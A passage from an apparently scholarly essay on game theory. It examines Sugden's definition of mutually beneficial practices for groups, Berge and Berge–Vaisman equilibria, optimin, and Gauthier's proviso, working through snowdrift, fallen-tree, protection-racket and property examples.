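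Not every failure of the participation condition is exploitation. The two diggers beside the coffee drinkers and the two unconnected pairs of traders both fail because some subgroup gets nothing from the rest. But A and B give C and D a way out of the snow, while the two pairs of traders give each other nothing. In the first case, arrows run from one subgroup to the other with no path back, so one side helps the other and gets nothing in return. In the second, no arrows run between the subgroups, so there are two separate arrangements, each of which may pass on its own.

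The arrows also reduce the checking needed. A group of *n* players has 2ⁿ − 2 subgroups to check, excluding the empty set and the whole group. That is 6 for three players, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty. With separate contributions, it is enough to pick one player and confirm that arrows lead from her to everyone else and from everyone else back to her, because any player can then reach any other through her.

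In games without separate contributions, the arrows are less reliable. We can draw an arrow from one player to another whenever the first, acting alone, could make the second worse off. If these arrows connect everyone to everyone, the participation condition holds, because every subgroup then has an arrow into it from a player outside who could hurt it. But the condition can also hold when the arrows don't connect everyone. Suppose that A often locks herself out, and her neighbours B and C each keep a spare key for her. A waters B's garden, and B and C look after each other's children. No arrow points to A, because if one neighbour lost the key, she could use the other's. But she would be worse off if both lost their keys, so she benefits from the two of them together. Every other subgroup also depends on someone outside it, so the participation condition holds.

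### Bystanders, passengers and treating the third as given

Adding a player who has no stake in the game changes the result. Suppose a villager watches the three drivers from her window and gets 0 whatever they do. Her maximin payoff is 0 and she can never get more, so the gain condition fails at every profile of the four-player game. The drivers' digging is therefore a mutually beneficial practice for the three of them but not for the group of four. Karpus and Radzvilas's own measure gives the same result. If a player's best payoff in the game is no better than their reference point for measuring her gains, nothing is mutually advantageous for a group that includes her.

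The obvious remedy is to leave the villager out, which is harmless here because the drivers cannot affect her. But if they were shovelling the snow onto her driveway, she would be worse off, and the practice would still count as mutually beneficial under a definition applied only to the three drivers. The definition does not determine who the players are, so whoever applies it has to decide whom to count.

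A passenger asleep in A's car is a harder case. She gains 4 if anyone digs, and she has no choice to make. If all three drivers dig, the payoffs are 2, 2, 2 and 4, and everyone gets more than their maximin payoff. But the participation condition fails at this and every other profile, because the three drivers together get nothing from the passenger. She has the same effect as a driver who refuses to dig, although nobody would blame her for it. Small children and the seriously ill are often in her position.

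Haller (2024), in *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*, assumes that every player has at least two strategies. This would exclude the sleeping passenger, but not a passenger who is awake and can choose only whether to hum. Although she has two strategies, the participation condition still fails because neither affects the drivers.

Sugden suggests a way out in a footnote about C, the driver who waits. If A and B take C's waiting as given, they are in effect playing a two-player game with each other:

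| C waits | B waits | B digs |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 4, −2 |
| **A digs** | −2, 4 | 1, 1 |

A and B can each guarantee 0, and (dig, dig) gives each of them 1, so digging is a mutually beneficial practice for the pair. Each could dig as their part of this practice while knowing that C was free riding. Sugden used this idea in his 1984 theory of why people contribute voluntarily to public goods, and he now regards that theory as a forerunner of team reasoning.

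The same move works for the passenger. Her behaviour is fixed, so the drivers can leave her out of the list of players and treat the arrangement as a practice among three people that also helps a fourth. The move is harder to justify for C, who could dig if she wanted to. If A and B take her waiting as given, they in effect grant her the free ride, though they may have no better option if they cannot persuade her to dig.

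The result also depends on which behaviour the players take as given. Suppose that A and B treat C as certain to dig. Each can then guarantee 4 by waiting, and no outcome gives either of them more, so there is no mutually beneficial practice for the pair. The profile in which all three dig passes when C is one of the players, but not when A and B treat her digging as fixed. The two-player game describes the situation well only if C's behaviour does not depend on theirs.

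### Spare hands and token help

The condition covers subgroups containing everyone but one player, so each player must be able to make someone else worse off by acting alone. This excludes arrangements with a margin of safety. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, two people can lift it, and a third person's help makes no difference. Clearing the road is worth 4 to each of three neighbours, and lifting lowers a person's payoff by 1. Anyone can guarantee 0 by staying at home, and nobody can guarantee more, because one person cannot lift the tree.

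If all three lift, each gets 3. But any one of them could have not lifted without making the other two worse off, so the profile fails the participation condition. If only two lift, they get 3 each and the third gets 4 without lifting, so this profile fails too. With fewer than two lifters, nobody gains. The game therefore has no mutually beneficial practice, even though everyone would be happy to have the tree gone and the players share the work equally at (lift, lift, lift). The same reasoning applies to the supporters of a candidate who wins by a thousand votes, since no single supporter's vote changed the result.

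This seems to be a real drawback of the definition, although the third neighbour's effort is wasted, and a definition based on what people gain from one another provides no grounds for crediting it. Suppose that a tree comes down on each of three days and the neighbours take turns, so that A and B lift on the first day, B and C on the second, and C and A on the third. Each gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, which is more than the 9 they would each get if everyone lifted every time. If C abandoned the rota, B would be left lifting alone on the second day and A on the third. Each player matters to the others, so the rota satisfies the definition. The definition therefore allows players to sit out on one occasion if the game also includes the occasions when they work.

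Road conventions do not have this problem. Each driver's compliance matters to someone even when millions of others comply, because a single driver who ignores right-of-way rules can hit somebody.

Redundant help does not count toward the participation condition, but a very small contribution can be enough to satisfy it. In the example of three drivers, A and B dig while C waits. If C lends A her gloves and this makes A 0.1 better off, the payoffs become 1.1, 1 and 4. The pair of A and B now satisfies the condition, because A would be worse off if C kept the gloves. Every other subgroup satisfies it as before, so the profile is now a mutually beneficial practice. B gains nothing from C, but the condition requires only that one member of the pair gain something.

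In a larger group, too, the condition depends on whether each player contributes anything, not on how much. If thirty cars are in the drift and all thirty drivers dig, the thirtieth lowers each of the others' share of the cost from 6/29 to 6/30. That saves each of them less than 0.01, but it is enough for the profile to pass. If she waits, the profile fails, just as it would if 28 drivers waited and two dug.

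### Later work

Little has been published on the extension to three or more players. In *On the Rationality of Team Reasoning and Some of its Normative Implications*, Hédoin discusses the idea that people may choose as participants in a mutually beneficial practice, but focuses on whether it is rational to reason this way at all.

Sugden's later work treats groups differently. *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2023) defines a voluntary interaction, for any number of players, as one that goes ahead only if every player agrees to it. If anyone refuses, everyone gets what they would have had without it. Those who enter ought to follow the usual practice for as long as the others do, as a passenger who has had a courteous taxi ride ought to tip if that is the custom. This definition requires consent where the 2014 definition requires contribution,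 and it has no test of subgroups. If all three drivers agreed in advance to a practice in which A and B dig while C waits, all three would benefit by this standard, since each gets more than the 0 that follows a refusal. The paper's model and experiment apply the idea to pairs, so free riding on a third party cannot arise in them.

*On Sugden's "mutually beneficial practice" and Berge equilibrium* (Crettez, 2017) relates the 2014 definition to Berge equilibrium, which Haller studies. In this equilibrium, the other players do as much for each player as they can.

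## Mutual support: being served as well as possible by the others

A Berge equilibrium is a strategy profile in which each player, given her own strategy, gets the highest payoff that the others can give her. In symbols, the profile *s\** is a Berge equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every combination *s₋ᵢ* of the others' strategies,

*uᵢ*(*s\*ᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*) ≤ *uᵢ*(*s\**)

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise her own payoff by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs, whereas in a Berge equilibrium, the others cannot raise her payoff by changing their strategies, even together, while she keeps hers. The Berge definition compares her payoff with the best the others could do for her, not with a baseline, so it does not show whether she gains relative to one.

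The French mathematician Claude Berge introduced the idea in a 1957 book, where one group of players does its best for the members of another. Zhukovskii later arrived at the present definition by taking each player in turn as the group to help and everyone else as the helpers (Larbani and Zhukovskii 2017, *Berge equilibrium in normal form static games*). For decades nearly all the research was in Russian. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, partly attribute this to a 1961 review by the economist Martin Shubik, who wrote that Berge's book would be "of little direct interest to economists".

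### Exchanging the payoffs

With two players, "the others" are a single person. In a Berge equilibrium Column picks the strategy that is best for Row, which is what a self-interested Column would do if he had Row's payoffs. Colman and colleagues prove that a profile is a Berge equilibrium of a two-player game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players have exchanged payoffs. Exchanging them in the Dilemma Game gives this table:

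| Dilemma Game, payoffs exchanged | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| **Row defects** | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player now gets 2 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium of this game, and so the only Berge equilibrium of the original, is (cooperate, cooperate).

In the Hi-Lo Game, exchanging the players' payoffs changes nothing, because they are always equal. Both (high, high) and (low, low) are therefore Berge equilibria. If Column plays low, the best Row can do for him is to play low too.

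With more than two players, exchanging payoffs is not enough to identify a Berge equilibrium. Colman and colleagues show that a Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium under every reassignment of the payoff functions in which no player keeps her own. The converse fails, as the fallen tree example shows. If all three neighbours stay at home, none can help another by lifting alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium after every such exchange. It is not a Berge equilibrium, because any two of them could clear the road for the third.

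### Why Vaisman added the maximin payoff

A player can be worse off in a Berge equilibrium than if she had relied on herself. Suppose that each of two friends has 3 and can do the other a favour that costs the giver 2 and is worth only 1 to the receiver. These are the payoffs of a game that Colman and colleagues analyse:

| Costly favours | Column refuses | Column does the favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Row refuses** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
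| **Row does the favour** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The only Berge equilibrium is for both to do the favour, which leaves each with 2. Either could have guaranteed 3 by refusing.

Konstantin Vaisman, a student of Zhukovskii, found in the 1990s that Berge equilibria can have this defect. He proposed also requiring that each player get at least her maximin payoff. Game theorists call this individual rationality, since a player who can secure more on her own has no self-interested reason to take part. A profile that meets both requirements is a Berge–Vaisman equilibrium. The game of costly favours has no such equilibrium.

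Vaisman's requirement is slightly weaker than Sugden's gain condition because it allows a player to get exactly her maximin payoff. In Karpus and Radzvilas's High Maximin game, (down, right) gives Column 10 and Row 9, which Row could have guaranteed himself. It is a Berge–Vaisman equilibrium but not a mutually beneficial practice.

In some games Vaisman's requirement holds automatically. Let *βᵢ* be the highest payoff that the others can assure player *i* even if she picks the strategy that is worst for her. In a Berge equilibrium she gets at least *βᵢ*, because the others could have assured her that much and are already doing their best for her. So if every player's *βᵢ* is at least her maximin payoff, every Berge equilibrium is also a Berge–Vaisman equilibrium. The Dilemma Game meets this condition, since Column can assure Row a payoff of 1 by cooperating and her maximin payoff is 0. The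 game of costly favours does not, since Column can assure Row only 2 and she can guarantee herself 3.

The added requirement does not remove the temptation to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Colman and colleagues use, mutual cooperation is a Berge–Vaisman equilibrium that gives each player 3, above the maximin payoff of 2, but a lone defector gets 4. This contradicts their claim that a selfish player could not do better by deviating alone from such an equilibrium.

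### The Snowdrift Game

A driver's payoff in the Snowdrift Game depends on her own choice and on how many of the other two dig.

| | Neither of the others digs | One digs | Both dig |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She digs** | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| **She waits** | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If a driver digs, the others serve her best by both digging. If she waits, they serve her best whenever at least one of them digs. At (dig, dig, dig) every driver gets 2, the most the others can give a driver who digs, so the profile is a Berge equilibrium. It is also a Berge–Vaisman equilibrium, since 2 exceeds each driver's maximin payoff of 0.

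At (dig, dig, wait), C gets 4, the most the others could give her. But A and B get 1 each, and C could raise both payoffs to 2 by digging, so the profile fails. Profiles with fewer diggers fail too. If only one driver digs, she gets −2 but would have gotten 2 if the others had dug too. If nobody digs, each driver gets 0 but would have gotten 4 if another driver had dug.

Sugden's definition also selects only (dig, dig, dig), but it differs from Berge equilibrium in the case of the fallen tree, which two people can lift without a third. If A and B lift while C stays at home, the profile is a Berge equilibrium, because C's help would add nothing for A or B. The profile in which all three lift is also a Berge equilibrium. Sugden's participation condition excludes both profiles. Berge equilibrium therefore rules out players who hold back useful help, but allows a free rider whose help would add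 nothing.

### Some help or the most help

The definitions also lead to different results when players can choose how much to give. Suppose three neighbours look after one another's children, and each gives 0, 1 or 2 afternoons a week. Every afternoon is worth 1 to each of the other two neighbours. The first afternoon lowers the giver's payoff by 1, and the second lowers it by a further *c*.

If everyone gives one afternoon, each player receives 2, gives up 1 and ends up with 1. Each player's maximin payoff is 0, which she can guarantee by giving nothing, so the gain condition holds. The participation condition also holds, because anyone who stopped giving would make both of the others worse off. Everyone giving one afternoon is therefore a mutually beneficial practice.

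It is not a Berge equilibrium. Given that A gives one afternoon, B and C could raise her payoff from 1 to 3 by each giving two. Whatever A gives, the others serve her best by giving as much as they can, and the same is true for B and C, so the only Berge equilibrium is for everyone to give two afternoons.

The cost of the second afternoon does not affect this result. When the definition is applied to A, it holds her own contribution fixed, and her costs with it. When it is applied to B or C, A's costs do not enter, because they are not part of B's or C's payoff. But the cost does affect whether the equilibrium is worth having:

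| Cost of the second afternoon | Each player's payoff if all give 1 | Each player's payoff if all give 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |

When the second afternoon costs 1, all three would be better off in the Berge equilibrium than in a practice that Sugden's definition permits. When it costs 2.5, the Berge equilibrium is still better than nothing but worse for everyone than if each gave one afternoon. When it costs 4, the Berge equilibrium leaves all three below their maximin payoffs, so the game has no Berge–Vaisman equilibrium, although everyone giving one afternoon is still a mutually beneficial practice.

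Sugden's definition requires only that each player give something that matters, while a Berge equilibrium requires each player to make the most useful contribution possible, even if the giver loses more than the others gain. The two ideas can still coincide, for example in the Snowdrift Game. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) reports that Crettez links them by treating Berge equilibria as a strategic foundation for team reasoning in some classes of games.

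### Existence and computation

Some games have no Berge equilibrium. In an example Colman and colleagues take from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, two housemates each paint their bedroom white or yellow. One wants the rooms to match and the other wants them to differ. If the rooms match, the first could please the second by repainting, and if they differ, the second could please the first.

Every finite two-player game has a Berge equilibrium if players may randomise. John Nash proved that every finite game then has a Nash equilibrium, and a Nash equilibrium of the game with the two players' payoffs exchanged is a Berge equilibrium of the original game. With three players, a Berge equilibrium may not exist even if players randomise. *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (Pykacz, Bytner and Frąckiewicz, 2018) gives such a game.

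A Berge equilibrium may not exist, because it requires each player to serve all the others at once, and their interests may conflict. In one example, Ann, Ben and Cal each wear red or blue. Ann gets 1 if Ben and Cal match, Ben gets 1 if Cal wears blue, and Cal gets 1 if Ben wears red. Otherwise they get 0. Serving Ben as well as possible requires Cal to wear blue with certainty, and serving Cal as well as possible requires Ben to wear red with certainty. Ann then gets 0, although Ben and Cal could have given her 1 by matching, so the game has no Berge equilibrium.

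Several published existence theorems do not account for this difficulty. Abalo and Kostreva (2004, 2005) assumed, among other things, that for each strategy of each player, the others have exactly one best way to serve her. In *A note on Berge equilibrium*, Nessah, Larbani and Tazdaït (2007) gave a game that meets these assumptions but has no Berge equilibrium, and added a condition that makes the theorems correct. A review by Larbani and Zhukovskii also reports a theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in randomised strategies, which the example of Ann, Ben and Cal refutes. A sound theorem in the same review assumes that, whatever profile the players start from, a single profile contains the best support for all of them, and that the strategy sets and payoffs meet some standard conditions on their shape.

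To find the Berge equilibria without randomisation, one marks, for each player and each of her strategies, the combinations of the others' strategies that give her the highest payoff. The equilibria are the profiles marked for every player. This is simple in principle, but the payoff table doubles in size with each added player who has two strategies.

*Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* (2019) concludes that Berge equilibria in which everyone randomises are rare. Each player must be indifferent among all the combinations of strategies the others might play, since otherwise they could serve her better by choosing the combination that is best for her. In an *n*-player game with two strategies each, the others have 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, and she can adjust only one probability, her own, to make them all equally good for her. Frank Riedel and Maria-Laura Torrente have since used computational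 algebra to determine whether a finite game has Berge equilibria and to compute them, according to Universität Bielefeld's *New Publication by Frank Riedel in Economic Theory* (2026).

### Objections

Much of the criticism concerns motives. Colman and colleagues interpret Berge equilibrium as the result of strong altruism, where each player cares only about raising the others' payoffs. They imagine a jazz lover and a classical music lover who each choose a record for the other as an anniversary present. They grant that such altruism is not the most common motive, but cite experiments that bring it out. In one, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma knowing that the other player had already defected. The experimenters led some of them to feel empathy for this player, who had been through a painful break-up, and 45% of that group cooperated anyway. Nobody in the control group did.

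The experiment is good evidence that people sometimes act this way, but the control group suggests that they need a special reason. About half of the choices in ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas are cooperative, which fits both altruism and team reasoning. The motive also differs from the one in Sugden's account, because a pure altruist cooperates even with a known defector, while Sugden's conditional cooperators do not.

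Larbani and Zhukovskii offer a different interpretation, based on the Golden Rule, in which each player does her best for the others and they do their best for her. But the definition covers only the case where everybody complies, so it does not protect a player if the others stop. In their example of two firms, each gets 20 if both keep their regular prices, but if one cuts its price, it gets 25 and the other gets 5.

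In *How to play games?*, Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2015) suggest that people pursue their own goals by choosing between Nash and Berge behaviour according to the situation. This account is hard to apply to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where a self-interested player does better by defecting, whatever she expects the other to do.

Players may also support one another at the expense of outsiders. Larbani and Zhukovskii analyse a market in which several firms sell the same product and each must supply at least a minimum quantity. A firm helps its rivals most by selling as little as it can, because this keeps the price up. In the Berge equilibrium every firm therefore sells the minimum, and for some values of costs and demand all of them make more profit than in the Nash equilibrium. Customers pay the higher price, but they are not players, so the definition of the equilibrium does not include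 their loss.

Savva and colleagues raise a problem in designing rules for such altruists. A planner who does not know people's preferences sets up a procedure, such as a vote, and wants its equilibria to produce exactly the outcomes her goal selects, whatever those preferences are. Suppose people may rank the outcomes in any strict order, and the goal never selects an outcome if everyone prefers some other one. If people play Berge equilibria, the planner can achieve such a goal only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always selects the favourite outcome of one fixed person.

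Mutual support conflicts with the goal of allowing every efficient outcome. Suppose that in one situation the efficient outcome *x* is Ann's worst and Ben's favourite. Some equilibrium must produce *x*. In that equilibrium the others are doing their best for Ann, yet she gets her worst outcome, so her strategy must lead to *x* whatever they do. Suppose that in another situation a different outcome *y* is Ben's worst and Ann's favourite. By the same argument, Ben has a strategy that leads to *y* whatever the others do. If both play these strategies, the outcome would have to be both *x* and *y*, which is impossible.

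The same impossibility holds for two self-interested players, but with three or more, a planner can achieve some efficient, non-dictatorial goals. Savva and colleagues also prove that any goal achievable with Berge players is achievable with self-interested ones. Their results concern procedures that must work for every possible set of preferences, so they do not show how well mutual support works in a particular game such as the Snowdrift Game, where it leads everyone to dig.

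## When the power to harm counts as a contribution

Berge equilibrium compares what a player gets with the best the others could do for her, while Sugden's gain and participation conditions compare it with the worst they could do to her. This worst case can include acts that nobody would ever choose, and a player who refrains from such an act counts as having given the others something.

### A free rider who could block the road

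Suppose that C has a third option in the Snowdrift Game, besides digging and waiting. She can block the road by shovelling snow back into the gap. This costs her 1 and cancels the benefit of 4 for everyone, while anyone who dug still bears the cost of digging.

| Who digs while C blocks | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| A and B | −3 | −3 | −1 |

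C never has a selfish reason to block, since waiting gives her at least 0. The new option also leaves every maximin payoff at 0, because each driver can still guarantee a payoff of 0 by waiting.

It does change the result for (dig, dig, wait), where the payoffs are 1, 1 and 4. In the original game this profile failed the participation condition because A and B together could lose nothing from anything C did. Now she could lower their payoffs from 1 each to −3 each. The pair therefore benefits from her participation, the other subgroups pass as before, and the profile becomes a mutually beneficial practice, although C still waits in her car while A and B dig. The result would be the same if blocking reduced her own payoff by 1,000.

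This can happen in any game. Giving one player an extra option can make the worst possible outcome for the others worse, but never better. Unless the option also raises what she can guarantee herself, every profile that met both conditions before still meets them, and some that failed may now pass. If each player had an option that would leave all the others worse off, the participation condition would not exclude any profile, because every subgroup would have someone outside it who could harm it.

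### A protection racket

With two players, a threat can make extortion count as mutual benefit. A owns a barn worth 10 to her. She can pay B 5 or refuse, and B can burn the barn or spare it. B loses nothing by burning it. Both get a payoff of 0 if A keeps her money and her barn.

| | B spares the barn | B burns the barn |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | −5, 5 | −15, 5 |
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −10, 0 |

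A can lose as much as 15 if she pays and 10 if she refuses, so her maximin payoff is −10. B's is 0, since he cannot make her pay. At (pay, spare) A gets −5 and B gets 5. Both get more than they could guarantee themselves, so the racket is a mutually beneficial practice.

Paying B to spare the barn is also the only mutually beneficial practice in this game. If A refuses to pay and B spares the barn anyway, B gets 0, which is no more than he can guarantee himself, so that practice fails the test. Someone in A's position who endorsed Sugden's Schema of Cooperative Team Reasoning, and had the assurance it requires, would conclude that she should pay as her part in a practice that benefits them both. The problem does not arise in Sugden's own examples, because every player in them can guarantee herself 0.

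### Counting only what people may rightfully do

Sugden suggests two ways to understand the maximin baseline. One follows Thomas Hobbes, who imagined life without government as a state of war. On this reading, anything a person can guarantee themselves by any means, regardless of what others do, cannot be a product of cooperation. The arson therefore belongs in the game, and A's baseline is −10.

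On the other reading, which is moral, the game's rules describe what people may legitimately do, not everything they are able to do. Sugden's example is an economy in which each person starts with some goods, may keep them, and may trade them with anyone who consents. Each person's maximin payoff is then the value to them of keeping what they have. Sugden does not choose between the readings.

Under the moral reading, the racket no longer counts as mutual benefit. B has no right to burn the barn, and without that option A can guarantee herself 0 by refusing to pay, so paying leaves her 5 below her baseline. Similarly, if C has no right to fill in the gap, she loses the option "block" and is a free rider again. But if the way out crosses C's land and she is entitled to close it, A and B need her permission, and it seems reasonable to say that she contributes by letting them through. The two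 cases have the same payoffs and differ only in who owns the land.

Excluding actions that violate rights can also remove too much, because anything the others already owe a player becomes part of her baseline. In the Market Game, the customer has no right to run off with the bread. If the game leaves out that option, the baker can be sure of 2, just like the baker whose insurer pays for stolen bread, and an ordinary sale no longer benefits him. Here too the game has to start earlier, when the customer may still rightfully walk away. The economy of consenting traders already has this feature. Similarly, if each driver in the snowdrift had a duty to dig, each could count on a payoff of 2 and nobody would gain from digging together.

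### Gauthier's proviso

The moral reading needs an account of which actions are rightful. The philosopher David Gauthier offered one in *Morals by agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from the agreements that rational people would make. He argued that the starting point for their bargaining must exclude any advantage that one person gains by making another worse off. He called this condition the proviso. It comes from Locke's requirement that people who take unowned things leave "enough, and as good" for others.

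Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, quote his clearest statement of it, which forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another". The baseline for both parts is the other person's absence. B worsens A's situation if A would have done better without B, and B betters his own if he does better than he would have done without A.

Gauthier used the proviso to argue that people have exclusive rights to use their own bodies and abilities. Someone alone in the world could use her own powers but nobody else's. If she goes on using only her own when others arrive, she gains nothing through them. If she uses theirs against their will, she gains and makes them worse off by interfering with their own use, which the proviso forbids.

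In the racket, A and B would each have 0 without the other. When A pays, A gets −5 and B gets 5, so B has gained by making A worse off, which violates the proviso.

The arson alone does not violate Gauthier's proviso. If A refuses and B burns the barn, she loses 10, but he is no better off than he would have been without her. Gauthier accepts a similar result in his example of two people who fish the same river, where the one upstream dumps waste that kills many of the other's fish. The polluter does not violate the proviso, because he would have been just as well off with nobody living downstream. So the proviso does not rule out "burn" when we calculate A's guarantee, which stays at −10. To exclude the racket, one has to apply the proviso as a further condition on (pay, spare) itself.

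The proviso does not exclude the free rider even then. A and B get 1 each while C waits in her car, and they would get 1 each if she were not there. Lehning (1990) points out in *Right Constraints* that the proviso forbids making people worse off but not failing to make them better off. It also does not forbid "block", which would leave C with −1 when she would have had 0 on her own. So (dig, dig, wait) satisfies the proviso and both of Sugden's conditions.

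A stricter wording in the same book forbids worsening the situation of others unless this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. It rules out the harmful option in both examples, because B loses nothing by sparing the barn and C would lose nothing by not blocking. But Hubin and Lambeth think this wording misrepresents Gauthier's view, and they also object that it ignores how large the harm is compared with the loss avoided. If B were burning stubble next door and would lose 0.1 by keeping the fire away from A's barn, the stricter wording would let him burn the barn down.

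Their other objections are to using a person's absence as the baseline. They imagine a cruel slave owner whose slaves would belong to an even crueller one without him. He exploits them, but since they would be worse off in his absence, he has not worsened their situation and does not violate the proviso. The same is true of B if a rival gang would otherwise charge A 8. It is also unclear how long an absence to imagine. If it is a whole lifetime, a parent could treat a child very badly without making her worse off, since she would not have existed without the parent.

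Hubin and Lambeth also think the proviso forbids too much. A bounty hunter who returns a fugitive to his victim earns a fee by making the fugitive worse off, yet this seems permissible. They therefore take the proviso to be a principle for a world in which everybody acts justly. That is enough to define a fair starting point, which was Gauthier's purpose, but it makes the proviso less useful for judging practices in which some people have already done wrong.

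### Counting only harm that pays

We can exclude "block" without a theory of rights. C would hurt herself by blocking, so A and B have little reason to fear it. *Super-Nash performance in games* (Ismail, 2023) uses this idea in a solution concept called optimin. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern remarked that a maximin player guards against an opponent's "desire to inflict a loss rather than to achieve a gain". An optimin player guards only against opponents who are trying to gain.

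A player's minimal payoff at a strategy profile is the lowest payoff she could receive if each of the other players either kept to the profile or switched to a strategy that would raise their own payoff if everyone else kept to it. A profile is an optimin point if no other profile gives some player a higher minimal payoff without giving another a lower one. Ismail illustrates the concept with the following game.

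| | Column plays left | Column plays centre | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 100, 100 | 100, 105 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays middle** | 105, 100 | 95, 95 | 0, 210 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 0, 0 | 210, 0 | 5, 5 |

Every pure strategy guarantees only 0, so the maximin criterion doesn't help the players choose. At (top, left), Column could gain 5 by switching to centre, but Row would still get 100. Column could also leave Row with 0 by switching to right, but he would lose 100 himself, so optimin excludes that switch. Row's minimal payoff is therefore 100, and Column's is too, by the same reasoning. At (middle, centre), Column could switch to right and get 210, which would leave Row with 0. The only optimin point is (top, left), while the only Nash equilibrium is (bottom, right), where both get 5.

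In the racket, optimin selects (refuse, spare). B gains nothing by burning the barn, so that possibility does not lower A's minimal payoff, which is 0. At (pay, spare), A's minimal payoff is −5. B's minimal payoff is 0 at both profiles, because at (pay, spare) A would gain by refusing to pay.

Optimin is a theory of how to play, however, and is unsuitable as a definition of mutual benefit. In the Snowdrift Game it selects the profile where everyone waits, because any driver who digs risks −2 if the others switch to waiting, and they would gain by switching. But its restriction on the other players could replace the unlimited worst case in the participation condition, so that the members of a complement could do only what would benefit them individually. At (dig, dig, wait), C has no profitable switch, so A and B gain nothing from her participation and the profile fails even if she could block.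 At (dig, dig, dig), she would gain by waiting, which would lower A's and B's payoffs by 1 each, so that profile still passes. The racket fails because B has no profitable way to hurt A.

Unfortunately, the new condition also excludes every Nash equilibrium. If no player would gain by switching, nobody counts as benefiting from the others' participation. (High, high) fails the condition in Hi-Lo, and the sale fails it in the Market Game, because the customer would lose by running off. The road conventions that Sugden uses to explain his participation condition would fail too. He imagines a million road users who follow one priority rule, and says that any 999,999 of them benefit from the compliance of the last. But a driver who ignores the rule risks a crash that would hurt her too, so her compliance would no longer count as a benefit to the others. Only practices that somebody would gain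 by abandoning could be mutually beneficial, which is the view that the Market Game was meant to refute.

Karpus and Radzvilas use a looser restriction. One baseline they consider is the lowest payoff a player could get if everyone played a rationalizable strategy. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, where that belief allows them only rationalizable strategies. This excludes any strategy that is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy gives the player more whatever the others do. Adding "block" to the Snowdrift Game lowers the worst payoff A could get from −2 to −6, but the lowest rationalizable payoff stays at 0 because waiting dominates both digging and blocking.

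They give two reasons for the restriction. First, players may begin by working out where self-interested play could lead, and judge everything else against that. Second, a baseline concerns what is good for one individual, so individual reasoning seems the right way to set it. They also mention the obvious objection that people who reason as a team are not using best-response reasoning.

A baseline of 0 does not rule out the free rider, since A and B each get 1 at (dig, dig, wait). The participation condition must also restrict the complement to rationalizable strategies. C's only rationalizable strategy is to wait, which she is already doing, so A and B gain nothing from her and the profile fails the condition. Hi-Lo is unaffected, because both of its strategies are rationalizable. The sale in the Market Game still passes, because a customer who expects the baker to keep the bread loses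 nothing by planning to run off with it, which makes that plan rationalizable.

The racket also passes. B gets the same payoff from burning as from sparing, so burning is an equally good reply, and A's lowest rationalizable payoff is −10. If burning lowered B's payoff by 1, say because he had to buy petrol, sparing would dominate it. A could then count on 0 by refusing, and the racket would fail.

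But even this depends on B choosing without knowing whether A has paid. A real racketeer waits to find out, and his strategy is to burn the barn if she refuses. If he expects her to pay, he loses nothing by this plan, because he expects never to carry it out. If she expects him to burn the barn when she refuses, she does best to pay. Both strategies are therefore rationalizable, so A's guarantee is again −10 and the racket passes the test however much B would lose by burning the barn. It is even an optimin point, because neither player gains by switching and any profile that gave A more than −5 would give B less than 5.

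A requirement that players be willing to carry out their plans if the other refused would exclude both B's plan, if burning cost him 1, and the customer's plan to run off with the bread. The baker could then guarantee himself 2, so the sale would no longer count as a benefit to him.

### The case for leaving threats in

Some harm does benefit the person who causes it. Suppose that B can raid the barn instead of burning it. A still loses 10, and B gets goods worth 5 to him but loses 1 in effort.

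| | B stays away | B raids the barn |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | −5, 5 | −15, 9 |
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

B gains 4 by raiding whether or not A pays, and A saves 5 by refusing whether or not B raids. If both follow their own interests, they end up with −10 and 4, although both would prefer (pay, stay away), which gives them −5 and 5. This game has the same structure as the Dilemma Game, but with extortion in place of mutual favours. No definition that uses only the order of each player's payoffs can distinguish the two games. That requires knowing who owns the barn, or how A would have fared without B.

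The economist James Buchanan would not have seen this as a defect. He began with people who have no laws or property rights. Each divides her effort between producing goods, guarding them and taking other people's, until nobody can do better by changing her own mix. Buchanan called the result the natural distribution and took it as the baseline for any first agreement. Guarding and raiding take effort but produce nothing, so both sides can gain by agreeing to do less of them. He illustrated this with the following payoffs.

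| | B respects A's property | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects B's property** | 19, 7 | 3, 11 |
| **A does not** | 22, 1 | 9, 2 |

Without an agreement, neither respects the other's property, and they get 9 and 2. These are also their maximin payoffs, so mutual respect, which gives 19 and 7, passes Sugden's test. The maximin baseline can differ from the natural distribution, because the natural distribution includes only harm that people would actually do. In Buchanan's world, that includes B raiding the barn but not C blocking the road, which C would never do.

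This example also provides the best argument against a baseline of rights. If the game left out theft because nobody has a right to steal, only (respect, respect) would remain. One person would be guaranteed 19 and the other 7, so neither would gain anything from the peace. For Buchanan, people acquire their rights through this agreement, so the rights cannot determine what they gain by making it. A treaty between two hostile states seems to benefit both for the same reason. John Nash's 1953 model of bargaining, in which each side chooses a threat before the two negotiate, likewise treats the power to harm as part of each side's contribution.

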